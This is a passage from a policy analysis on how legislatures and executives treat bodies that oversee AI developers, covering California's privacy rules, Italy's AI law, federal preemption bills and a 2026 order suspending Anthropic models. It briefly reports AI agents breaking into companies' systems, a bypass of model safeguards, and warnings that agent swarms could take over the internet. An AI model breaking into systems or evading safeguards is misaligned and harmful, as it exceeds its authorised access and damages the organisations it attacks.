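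Moving quickly helps an attacker win the vote, but it does not protect the law from being reversed later. Ukraine's parliament has one chamber, and the president's party had a majority in it, so Zelenskyy could use the same procedure to pass the first law in a day and to undo it in a day. Such a reversal would be much harder in the United States, where a law restoring an agency's powers would again need the consent of both chambers and the president.

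Asking for less does not reliably help an attacker. Of the three African governments, the Gambia made the most modest demands and got nothing, and Mugabe won after rejecting every compromise. Kenya did do better with a smaller demand, getting its amendments after it failed to abolish the East African court.

These cases are all well known, most of them because the attack was serious and the outcome dramatic. Alter and colleagues chose their three courts because the threats against them were credible, and they warn that most supposed backlashes against international courts amount to angry speeches and proposals that nobody pursues. When governments do revise the treaties behind such courts, they usually expand the courts' powers. Famous cases therefore cannot show how often attacks succeed, or even how often they happen. They also leave out attacks that succeed quietly, such as jurisdiction-stripping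 clauses that few voters notice, and bodies that softened their rulings early enough to avoid an attack.

There are also about as many possible causes as cases, so several explanations fit equally well. A single counterexample is more informative because it can disprove a general claim. The KPK case disproves the claim that public trust and large protests will always protect an agency, and the SADC Tribunal case disproves the claim that a court is safe if every government must agree to change it. Ukraine's success cannot show that protests usually work, because the failed protests that would test this claim are much less likely to be remembered.

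## What legislatures have done to bodies that oversee AI developers

No legislature is known to have abolished or defunded a body for issuing a binding ruling against a frontier developer, mostly because such rulings are rare. The closest match to the older cases involves a California privacy regulator, which proposed rules on automated decisions in 2024 and weakened them in 2025 after legislators, business groups and the governor objected.

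### California's rules on automated decisions

Voters created the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) in 2020 by approving Proposition 24, a ballot initiative that strengthened the state's consumer privacy law. The agency oversees businesses that handle Californians' personal data, including AI developers. Its rules on automated decisions would also have applied to many employers, lenders and other companies that only use the technology.

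Proposition 24 ordered the agency to write rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and people's rights over automated decisions, but did not define an automated decision. The agency published its draft in November 2024. The draft covered software that made a decision, replaced a human decision-maker or substantially helped a human decide. According to CPPA's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2024), a business using such software would have had to notify people beforehand and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The draft also had rules on training AI with personal data and on behavioural advertising, which targets people based on profiles of their online activity.

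The agency estimated that businesses would spend $3.5 billion on compliance in the first year. Of this, $2.1 billion was for cybersecurity audits and only $0.8 billion for automated decisions, according to CMC (2024), a report for the California Chamber of Commerce that called the total much too low. CPPA (2024) estimated that businesses would gain an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years from fewer cybercrimes, the only benefit it could quantify. Cybersecurity therefore accounted for most of the estimated costs and all of the estimated benefits, although the political fight was mainly about AI.

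On 19 February 2025, 18 members of the California Legislature told the agency in *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025) that it had no authority to regulate any AI. They came from both parties but made up only 15% of the legislature. They asked the board to redraft all of the regulations, citing the full $3.5 billion and a forecast of 98,000 initial job losses but leaving out the benefits.

Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Recruited to Fight Privacy Agency's AI Rule* (2025) reports that Jacqui Irwin, the Democrat who signed the letter first, confirmed that the Chamber of Commerce had drafted it. The Chamber declined to say whether it had played a role. Hall and Miler found that lobbyists gave friendly members of Congress data and draft questions, but in this case a lobby wrote the whole text. The signers may have agreed with all of it, but objecting took them very little work.

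### Why the legislators wrote a letter

Legislators had few stronger tools, because California's constitution bars the legislature from amending or repealing a voter-passed initiative without voters' approval, unless the initiative allows it. Proposition 24 allows amendments by a simple majority of both houses and the governor's signature, but only if they are consistent with the initiative's purposes and further them. A law taking away the agency's authority over automated decisions would probably have been challenged in court. Proposition 24 also guarantees the agency at least $10 million a year from the state's general fund, so legislators could not easily cut its funding below that amount.

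This protection has gaps. One stated aim of Proposition 24 is to strengthen privacy "while giving attention to the impact on business and innovation", and a legislature defending a narrower law could have relied on those words. Whoever appoints a member of the agency's board can also remove that member without cause, and legislative leaders appoint two of the five members.

In January 2025, Vinhcent Le, who had led the drafting of the AI rules, lost his board seat, which the speaker of the Assembly fills. In an April letter published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), a coalition of unions and privacy groups listed Le's removal among the forms of pressure on the agency. The coalition offered no evidence about the motive.

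### Whether the agency had exceeded its mandate

The legislators had a reasonable case that the agency had gone too far. CalChamber's *CCPA Rulemaking* (2025), filed the day before the legislators' letter, sets it out in detail. Proposition 24 does not mention artificial intelligence. It authorises rules on people's rights to see and opt out of automated decisions, but the agency had written more than 45 pages that also dealt with bias, explanations and the training of models. CalChamber argued that a decision is not automated if a person can overturn it, so software that only helps a human decide should fall outside the rules.

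The Chamber's strongest support came from Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped draft Proposition 24. He told the board in November 2024 that the drafters had deliberately left automated decision-making out of the clause on risk assessments. Mactaggart had campaigned for stronger privacy law, so he had no obvious reason to read the clause narrowly.

The Chamber also objected on democratic grounds to five unelected board members adopting by regulation what elected politicians had just rejected. In 2024, several bills with similar requirements had failed in the legislature or been vetoed by the governor. The Chamber added that legislators had removed the agency's role from one of these bills, AB 2930. But the amendment it cited made only a small change, dropping a requirement for state government bodies to send reports to the agency.

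But the claim that the agency had no authority over any AI went too far. Jennifer Sheridan, a privacy lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that Proposition 24 requires the agency to regulate automated decisions, including profiling, and to make businesses explain the logic behind them. She doubted that anyone could write such rules without affecting AI. The initiative also doesn't require the agency to consult the legislature. In 2024, legislators themselves amended the privacy law to cover personal information held in AI systems that can output it.

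### The agency's retreat

The board had begun to back down before the governor intervened publicly. In early April 2025 it told its staff to revise the draft, according to MultiState's *California Agency Retreats on Bold AI Regulation Plans* (2025). Mactaggart worried that companies might overwhelm the small agency with lawsuits, or persuade Congress to replace California's privacy protections with weaker federal ones.

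Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to the board on 23 April, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* quotes him as saying the agency could do its job "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate". He added that his office had been raising its concerns with the agency's staff for a year.

In May the board voted unanimously for a much narrower draft. It no longer covered behavioural advertising, removed the phrase "artificial intelligence" and applied to fewer kinds of automated decision. Critics said employers could avoid the rules by claiming that a person made the final choice. Agency staff estimated that the changes would cut first-year costs from $834 million to $143 million and exempt 90% of the businesses originally covered, according to LAist's *California regulator weakens AI rules*. The $834 million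 matches the share of the original $3.5 billion that came from automated decisions.

The board adopted the final rules unanimously on 24 July (Bloomberg Government, *California Privacy Agency Adopts Automated Tech, Cyber Rules*, 2025). CalChamber (2025) complained the same day that the board had ignored the governor and the legislators, a claim that is hard to reconcile with an 83% cut in the estimated cost.

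The legislators' letter was partly correction and partly backlash. Their objection to the AI provisions rested on a plausible reading of the law, although no court had ruled on it. But they also wanted the agency to rewrite its rules on cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, citing mainly the cost, even though Proposition 24 plainly required rules on both. The board seems to have retreated pre-emptively, since nobody had changed its powers. It might have narrowed the draft somewhat anyway, because Mactaggart had criticised its breadth three months before the letter.

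### Italy passes over its data protection authority

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, made one of the first binding rulings against a frontier developer. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. Its reasons included that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy, and Matteo Salvini, a deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and a way to object to the use of personal data for training. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million.

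Under the EU's AI Act, each member state must choose national authorities to supervise AI systems. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked for this role in 2024, but parliament gave it to two government agencies in Law 132 of 2025. The Agency for Digital Italy promotes AI and oversees the bodies that certify AI systems, while the National Cybersecurity Agency inspects systems and can impose penalties. Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025) notes that the European Commission had objected to the draft because it wanted the supervisors to be as independent as the Garante.

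The government kept both agencies in the draft decree it approved in June 2026 to carry out the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *AI* (2026). The Garante and financial regulators remain responsible for their own fields. The government issued a final decree on authorities and penalties in October.

No public evidence links the choice of agencies to the order against ChatGPT. Salvini, a senior minister, criticized the order, but he did so about a year before the government proposed the law. Spain also gave a leading role in AI supervision to a government agency, although its data protection authority had not blocked ChatGPT.

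The Garante also kept its existing powers. They come mainly from the EU's data protection law, which Italy's parliament cannot narrow, and in January 2025 the Garante used them to order a block on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. Parliament probably did not mean to punish the Garante, because Law 132 also gave it a new power. Some medical researchers must now notify the Garante before processing data for AI projects, and it can forbid them to go ahead.

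On this evidence, the Italian law is neither backlash nor correction. It did give AI supervision to less independent agencies, and the ministers responsible may privately have preferred a more accommodating supervisor. But legislatures choose between existing agencies for many reasons, including technical expertise and a wish to promote an industry.

### Overseers that legislatures declined to create

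California legislators had already dropped plans for a more specialised AI regulator, the Frontier Model Division. The original version of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most expensive AI models, would have created this office, required developers to certify to it each year that they were complying with the law, and allowed it to charge them fees.

An Assembly committee removed the division from the bill in August 2024, after Anthropic and other critics asked for changes. The amended bill gave some of the division's work to a nine-member board inside an existing state agency. The board would have decided which models the law covered and written rules for auditors. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, so neither body was created.

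California's 2025 law, SB 53, relies on existing offices. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, as Brookings explains. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Frontier Model Division had never ruled on anything, so its removal was neither backlash nor correction. The removal still helps explain why there are so few cases of backlash in AI. A company that expects a regulator to be expensive does better to oppose it before it exists, when anyone who can block the bill can stop it. Once the regulator exists, abolishing it is harder because anyone in the same position can block the repeal.

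Utah's legislature also declined to create new oversight in 2026. A Republican bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate after a White House office called it "unfixable" in a letter to the Senate majority leader. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one. He plans to bring the bill back.

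Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have let the attorney general act against companies whose systems discriminated in important decisions such as hiring. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before the law could be enforced and before any court had ruled, the governor signed the legislature's replacement, which relies mainly on notifying people. The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The replacement may have been a sensible correction of a law that many people thought unworkable, or a concession to the lawsuits. It was not backlash against an overseer, since the attorney general had not enforced the original law against anyone.

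### Federal preemption of state laws

Congress can take away a state regulator's power by preempting the laws it enforces, without mentioning the regulator. It can do this even to a regulator that the state's own legislature cannot easily weaken. Proposition 24 limits what California's legislature can do to the state's privacy agency, but it does not bind Congress.

| Date | Proposal | What states would have lost | What happened |
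|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Power to enforce most AI laws for ten years | The Senate removed it |
| November and December 2025 | Clause for the annual defence bill | A similar power | Congress left it out |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft | Power over how developers build models, for three years | Its sponsors split it into separate bills |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Power to add duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | It remains in committee, and one sponsor is rewriting it |

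The ten-year moratorium began in the House version of the same 2025 budget bill that halved the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's maximum funding. On 12 May the CPPA wrote to the responsible House committee that the clause threatened the protections voters had told the agency to provide. The agency had voted to weaken its own rules less than two weeks earlier, so Mactaggart's fear of Congress had some basis.

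The House passed the moratorium as part of the bill. Senators then tied it to federal broadband money to get it past the Byrd rule. But on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

Supporters tried again that November through the annual defence bill. In a letter to the leaders of both chambers, members of Congress opposed any such clause (Matsui, 2025). The final defence law did not include one. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

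The Great American AI Act draft would have left state regulators more power. Its sponsors, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed to preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but not laws on how people use them. The draft would also have required developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violating its safety requirements.

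Trahan's office said the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State attorneys general would still have enforced the standards, but Congress would have written them. A state office could therefore have kept its staff and cases while the state's legislature lost the power to strengthen the rules.

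Supporters of federal preemption argue that companies operating nationwide face too many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, argued at a December debate that small companies suffer most and may withdraw from some states.

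Opponents fear that Congress would stop states from acting and then fail to act itself. Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year preemption. LawAI, a legal research institute, thought Congress should reject the draft as written, but that a version with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

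The 2025 moratorium had much in common with backlash, because its supporters wanted to relieve companies of a burden and it would have replaced state laws with, in LawAI's words, "essentially nothing". But hardly any state body had yet ruled against an AI developer, so supporters were mostly trying to prevent burdens they expected. The 2026 draft is better described as neither backlash nor correction, because it would have replaced state rules with federal ones and let state officials help enforce them.

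### The bills of late 2026

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would have created a new under secretary of commerce to license independent verification organizations, which would have assessed developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The commerce secretary could have suspended a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas it covered.

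In November the Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and they will take control in January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting a testing and audit bill that would also allow stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

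Two more bills followed within weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them with Trahan's:

| Bill | Who would assess models | Main power over developers | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organizations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
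| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards before use, even inside the company | Two Democrats and one Republican |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable, since the leading House proposal had included preemption only months before.

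The SAFE AI Act would change CAISI the most. The center, whose tests are now voluntary, could limit how fast models' capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would also be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of these measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt models.

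The sponsors of these bills want to give overseers more power rather than less, partly in response to incidents such as the one in July 2026, when an AI agent built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. As of early December, none of the three bills had become law.

The Democrats will have 56 Senate seats, so even if all of them support a bill, they will need four Republicans to end a filibuster. They will also need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. In September he dismissed AI executives' calls for a slowdown and called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax". His administration has since agreed on voluntary audits with six companies, but he might still reject a regulator with the power to block a model. A new moratorium on state laws would also face obstacles, because the Democrats will control what reaches the floor in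 both chambers.

If Congress passes a bill that protects stronger state laws, someone will have to decide which laws are stronger. A state might require more frequent audits than the federal law but give developers longer to report an incident. Supporters of the state law would call it more protective, while a company facing an order under it could argue the opposite in court. Trahan has published only an outline of her revised bill, and it is not yet clear who would settle such a dispute.

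## Where comparisons with courts and regulators fail

The older cases are a guide to AI oversight only where AI oversight bodies resemble the courts and regulators in those cases. The two are likely to differ in eight ways.

| Difference | Courts and older regulators | Bodies that oversee AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Constitutions for many courts, statutes for regulators | Statutes, contracts or neither |
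| Record | Often decades of rulings | Few rulings or none |
| Main threat | Often the legislature | In 2026, often the executive |
| Opponents | Companies that openly fought the ruling | Companies whose leaders have asked for slower development |
| Speed | Rulings that mattered for years | Models that rivals can overtake within months |
| Recovery | Failures that society survived | Possibly a failure that it would not survive |
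| Rivalry | Mostly domestic disputes | Competition with China |
| Evidence | Findings that outsiders could often check | Findings about models that few people can test |

### Legal status and reputation

The US Constitution protects the Supreme Court's rulings and jurisdiction in ways that no AI body can match. Lawyers also have reasons to defend the courts, and the American Bar Association opposed both Roosevelt's plan in 1937 and Senator Jenner's bill in 1958.

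AI researchers and computer security experts are the nearest equivalent for AI bodies, but many of them work for the companies under scrutiny. They have also taken both sides on whether government should restrict AI. In June 2026, more than 80 security executives and experts protested when the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support a way of slowing AI development.

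Dependence on ordinary statutes is a strong reason not to compare AI bodies with constitutional courts, but it hardly affects the comparison with regulators, since the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration depend on them too. Some AI overseers are better protected than these agencies, such as California's privacy agency, which voters created.

Having no statute at all is a more serious weakness. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, then less than two years old, and changed its mission. The institute, now CAISI, still tests frontier models, so Wallsten (2026) goes too far in *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development* by describing this as a complete change from safety to deregulation. But the department could redirect the institute without a vote in Congress, whereas taking away the FTC's powers in 1980 would have required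 legislation.

CAISI has a short record. In May 2026 it judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. In July it found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. Neither finding burdened American developers, so they give little idea of how the center would fare after a ruling that did.

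A longer record might not do much to protect a body that oversees AI developers. Indonesia's anti-corruption commission was the country's most trusted institution when it lost its powers, while the West African court kept all of its powers although it was only a few years old.

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 a single cabinet member took two of the most capable AI models off the market. Anthropic had released one of them, Fable 5, on 9 June as a version of its more restricted Mythos 5 with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours helping the company test those safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had then approved the release (The Straits Times,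 *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

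Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. He relied partly on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control new technologies essential to national security. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), his reasoning was novel in treating an AI model itself as a controlled item and access to it as an export. Export-control experts doubted that the department had this authority, since customers use such models remotely and never receive a copy.

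On 26 June Lutnick let some approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to vetted partners, as the government had requested. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

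Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on the release of future models and report malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The government published none of this in the Federal Register, where US agencies normally announce their rules.

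The spatial model of legislation does not fit these events, because Lutnick did not need anyone's vote. Gridlock in Congress would have protected his order, just as it can protect a regulator's ruling. Congress probably could not have used even the Congressional Review Act against the order, because the Act excludes rules that apply only to a named party.

The order was also unusual because it was stricter than the result of the earlier tests. In most older cases, politicians wanted a body to be more lenient. If the anonymous account of the approval is right, one part of the government cleared Fable 5, but that did not stop another from blocking it three days after its release.

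The administration has kept this informal power. A presidential order of 2 June called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing models before release. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have made such reviews compulsory without a statute. But in August the administration reportedly completed a framework that the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes as voluntary in name only. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

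Executive branches have threatened older bodies too. African governments led the attacks on three regional courts, and *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the US president more control over regulators. Lutnick's order targeted a developer rather than an overseer, but it is still strong evidence that a study of legislatures alone will miss much of the danger to AI oversight in the United States. Europe differs because the European Commission is both the EU's executive and its overseer of frontier models.

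### Developers who ask for oversight

The leaders of four frontier developers endorsed slower AI development within nine hours on 12 September 2026, whereas broadcasters and cereal makers never asked the FTC to restrict advertising to children (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay at 10 a.m. arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, agreed an hour later. Sam Altman followed at 12:30 p.m., and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, at 7 p.m.

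Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to stop training models. Anthropic promised these evaluators desks, badges, laptops and roughly the same access as its own risk staff, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt the idea, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei thought a wider slowdown would need China's cooperation and antitrust exemptions so that competitors could coordinate.

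According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak to carry out serious cyberattacks or act coherently on their own. By September 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and a researcher had publicly resigned from Anthropic over the danger.

Others doubted the leaders' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He wrote that if they did not, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to their own advantage. WLRN reported that President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

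Some companies have asked for regulation that would burden them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette maker, supported the 2009 law that let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, while smaller rivals complained that it would lock in the company's lead. In 2015 Philip Morris joined other cigarette makers in suing the agency over its guidance on label changes. Used-car dealers also supported a mild Federal Trade Commission rule only briefly.

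Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is also mixed. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, proposed requiring outside testing and letting the government block dangerous models. When the government blocked a model that month, Anthropic complied but disputed the finding, saying the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

These positions are compatible, because Anthropic wanted a statute to set out a fair procedure, whereas the order came in an unpublished letter. But almost any company that loses a case can find fault with the procedure.

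Competition can also weaken a sincere commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train models above certain capability levels without proven safeguards. It would now delay development only if it led the field and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. Wallsten notes that the company gave competitive pressure as a reason.

The leaders' statements probably make it easier to create an overseer, but they are weak evidence that developers will accept its rulings. A company can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still fight an order that delays only its own model.

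### What voters want

Regulators often lose public attention after the scandal that created them, but AI regulation currently has wide public support. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, 77% said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Fox News, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, 2026). 80% said regulation should put protecting the public first, while 19% chose promoting innovation. The poll was taken before the order against Anthropic and the summer's hacking incidents, so those events cannot explain the result.

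Public support for regulating AI was still high in the autumn. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans, wanted more regulation. That was up six points since December 2025, and only 12% wanted less. People most trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry to regulate AI. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported a separate poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to do so. Navigator is a progressive group, but the other surveys also found support for regulation.

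These results may encourage legislators to support oversight publicly. Berkowitz noted that, before the midterm elections, members of Congress were discovering that they could gain politically by cracking down on AI. If so, a legislator who openly attacked a well-known AI regulator would be taking a risk.

Public opinion gives an AI overseer only modest protection, because people who support regulation may not defend a particular regulator. Voters ranked AI below inflation and the economy in the Navigator poll, and few are likely to follow a dispute over an audit requirement. Congress has often restricted courts through inconspicuous clauses, and developers could seek similar clauses against an AI overseer.

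Voters have also opposed data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. Olson's theory explains this better than it explains general support for AI regulation, because people who live near a planned data centre may expect higher electricity bills, noise or pressure on the water supply, and so have a reason to organise. Amodei sees their hostility largely as an outlet for broader economic worries about AI.

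If he is right, these campaigns could become a wider movement against the industry. But a group formed to block a building has no obvious reason to defend CAISI's budget. A developer could meet the group's demands by paying for electricity or building elsewhere while still opposing model tests.

### Fights that outlast the model

The two sides in the stock options dispute argued over much the same accounting rule from 1993 to 2004. AI models change much faster. Five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which overtook Fable 5 on a major coding leaderboard.

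AI developers release new models quickly, so an override of one decision is less useful to them. Suppose a company releases a new model every six months and a regulator delays each release by one month. If Congress takes two years to reverse one of these delays, the company will already have released four newer models. But if Congress abolishes the regulator's power to delay releases, every later model comes out a month sooner. AI developers therefore have more reason than most companies to attack an overseer's powers instead of its individual rulings.

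Opponents of an AI oversight body may gain a lot from temporary measures, because a two-year moratorium or a spending rider could cover several generations of models. In the older cases involving courts and regulators, a delay of this length often left the main dispute unresolved.

The economist Steven Callander, whose work Wallsten discusses, describes regulating a new industry as a race between policymakers, who need time to learn enough to act, and the industry, which gains political power in the meantime. Waiting could therefore lead to better-informed rules but also a stronger lobby against them.

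Legislatures can sometimes act quickly. Ukraine's parliament reversed itself within days, and Congress can act through its yearly spending bills. The difference in speed is real, but it probably affects which kind of attack developers prefer more than whether they attack.

### Failures that society might not survive

Past regulators often gained power after the kind of failure they were meant to prevent. In 1962 Congress strengthened the Food and Drug Administration's control over new drugs after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. The Enron collapse led to a new audit regulator and helped the Financial Accounting Standards Board win its second fight over stock options. These failures did great harm, but governments could still learn from them.

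A catastrophic AI failure might not leave society a chance to recover. In September, Altman called it unacceptable to take about a 10% chance of "killing everybody" by the end of the decade. Amodei has put the chance that things go very badly at 25%. He also warned that within six to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Society could probably recover from that disaster.

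Nuclear regulators face comparable stakes, and they have learned from accidents that did limited damage. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US regulator tightened its requirements for reactor operators. Wallsten also cites Eric Schlosser, who concluded in his history of American nuclear weapons that safety came more from near misses and improvised engineering than from strategic theory.

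Something similar may already be happening with AI. None of the hacking incidents disclosed by mid-September had caused significant damage, but legislators cited one when they proposed new controls. Amodei thought AI in mid-2026 was more like aircraft than nuclear material, but that this could soon change.

The argument about recovery depends on contested forecasts. Trump rejects them, and the leaders who make them have commercial interests. If the forecasts are even partly right, history still helps estimate how likely legislatures are to weaken an overseer, but it understates the harm a temporary weakening could do. A 20-year gap in gun research greatly harmed knowledge, but Congress could fund the research again.

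### Competition with China

Companies have long warned that regulation would help foreign competitors. In the mid-2000s, critics of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act argued that it was driving stock market listings to London. AI developers can make a more serious version of this argument, because China is also a military rival.

RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) argued that the restrictions of June 2026 threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese companies a victory. Amodei accepted a similar limit in his September essay, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies were ahead. CAISI estimated that two leading Chinese models were six to eight months behind. If the lead is that short, Amodei's rule would allow a slowdown of months at most.

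CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Respondents also generally wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. Doing both would be hard unless China slowed down too, so a politician could cite the survey to support or oppose a strict ruling.

Fear of China can also lead to tighter control. Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models partly because Chinese military intelligence might use them. French President Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if their government could switch off access overnight, according to The National Law Review.

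The rivalry with China distinguishes AI oversight from most older cases. It probably makes a general limit on American development harder to defend, but it may make it easier to defend a ruling that keeps a dangerous model away from foreign governments.

### Findings that few people can check

When the Food and Drug Administration tried to ban saccharin, other scientists could repeat the experiments on rats. Outsiders could check much less in the dispute over Fable 5.

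Anthropic said the government gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass. The company concluded, from a report it believed to be the basis for the order, that the method amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, as saying the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers.

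Independent researchers could not test these claims on Fable 5 because Anthropic had disabled it for all customers. Publishing the details of a serious bypass might also have helped attackers. The security experts who protested may have been right, but the public had to decide whether to believe them or the officials without seeing the evidence.

Drug and nuclear regulators also work with secrets and can still regulate effectively. Drug companies give regulators trial data containing confidential business information, and nuclear regulators keep security plans from the public. But drug regulators can publish summaries of their reasoning, and other researchers can run new trials.

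Testing an AI model is harder in some ways. Wallsten points out that a model's abilities depend on how people use it, so nobody can test every possible use. A developer can also change the safeguards after the test, and outsiders usually need the developer's permission to examine the model closely. These problems are less severe for models that anyone can download.

If few people can check an overseer's finding, a company can more easily call it baseless, and the overseer's supporters have less evidence to answer with. It is also harder to tell whether a legislature is correcting a mistake or retaliating against an accurate finding. The difficulty of checking findings may be the most important difference between AI oversight and the older cases, but other regulators also deal with secrecy, and their experience shows that governments can reduce the problem.

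### Comparisons that still hold

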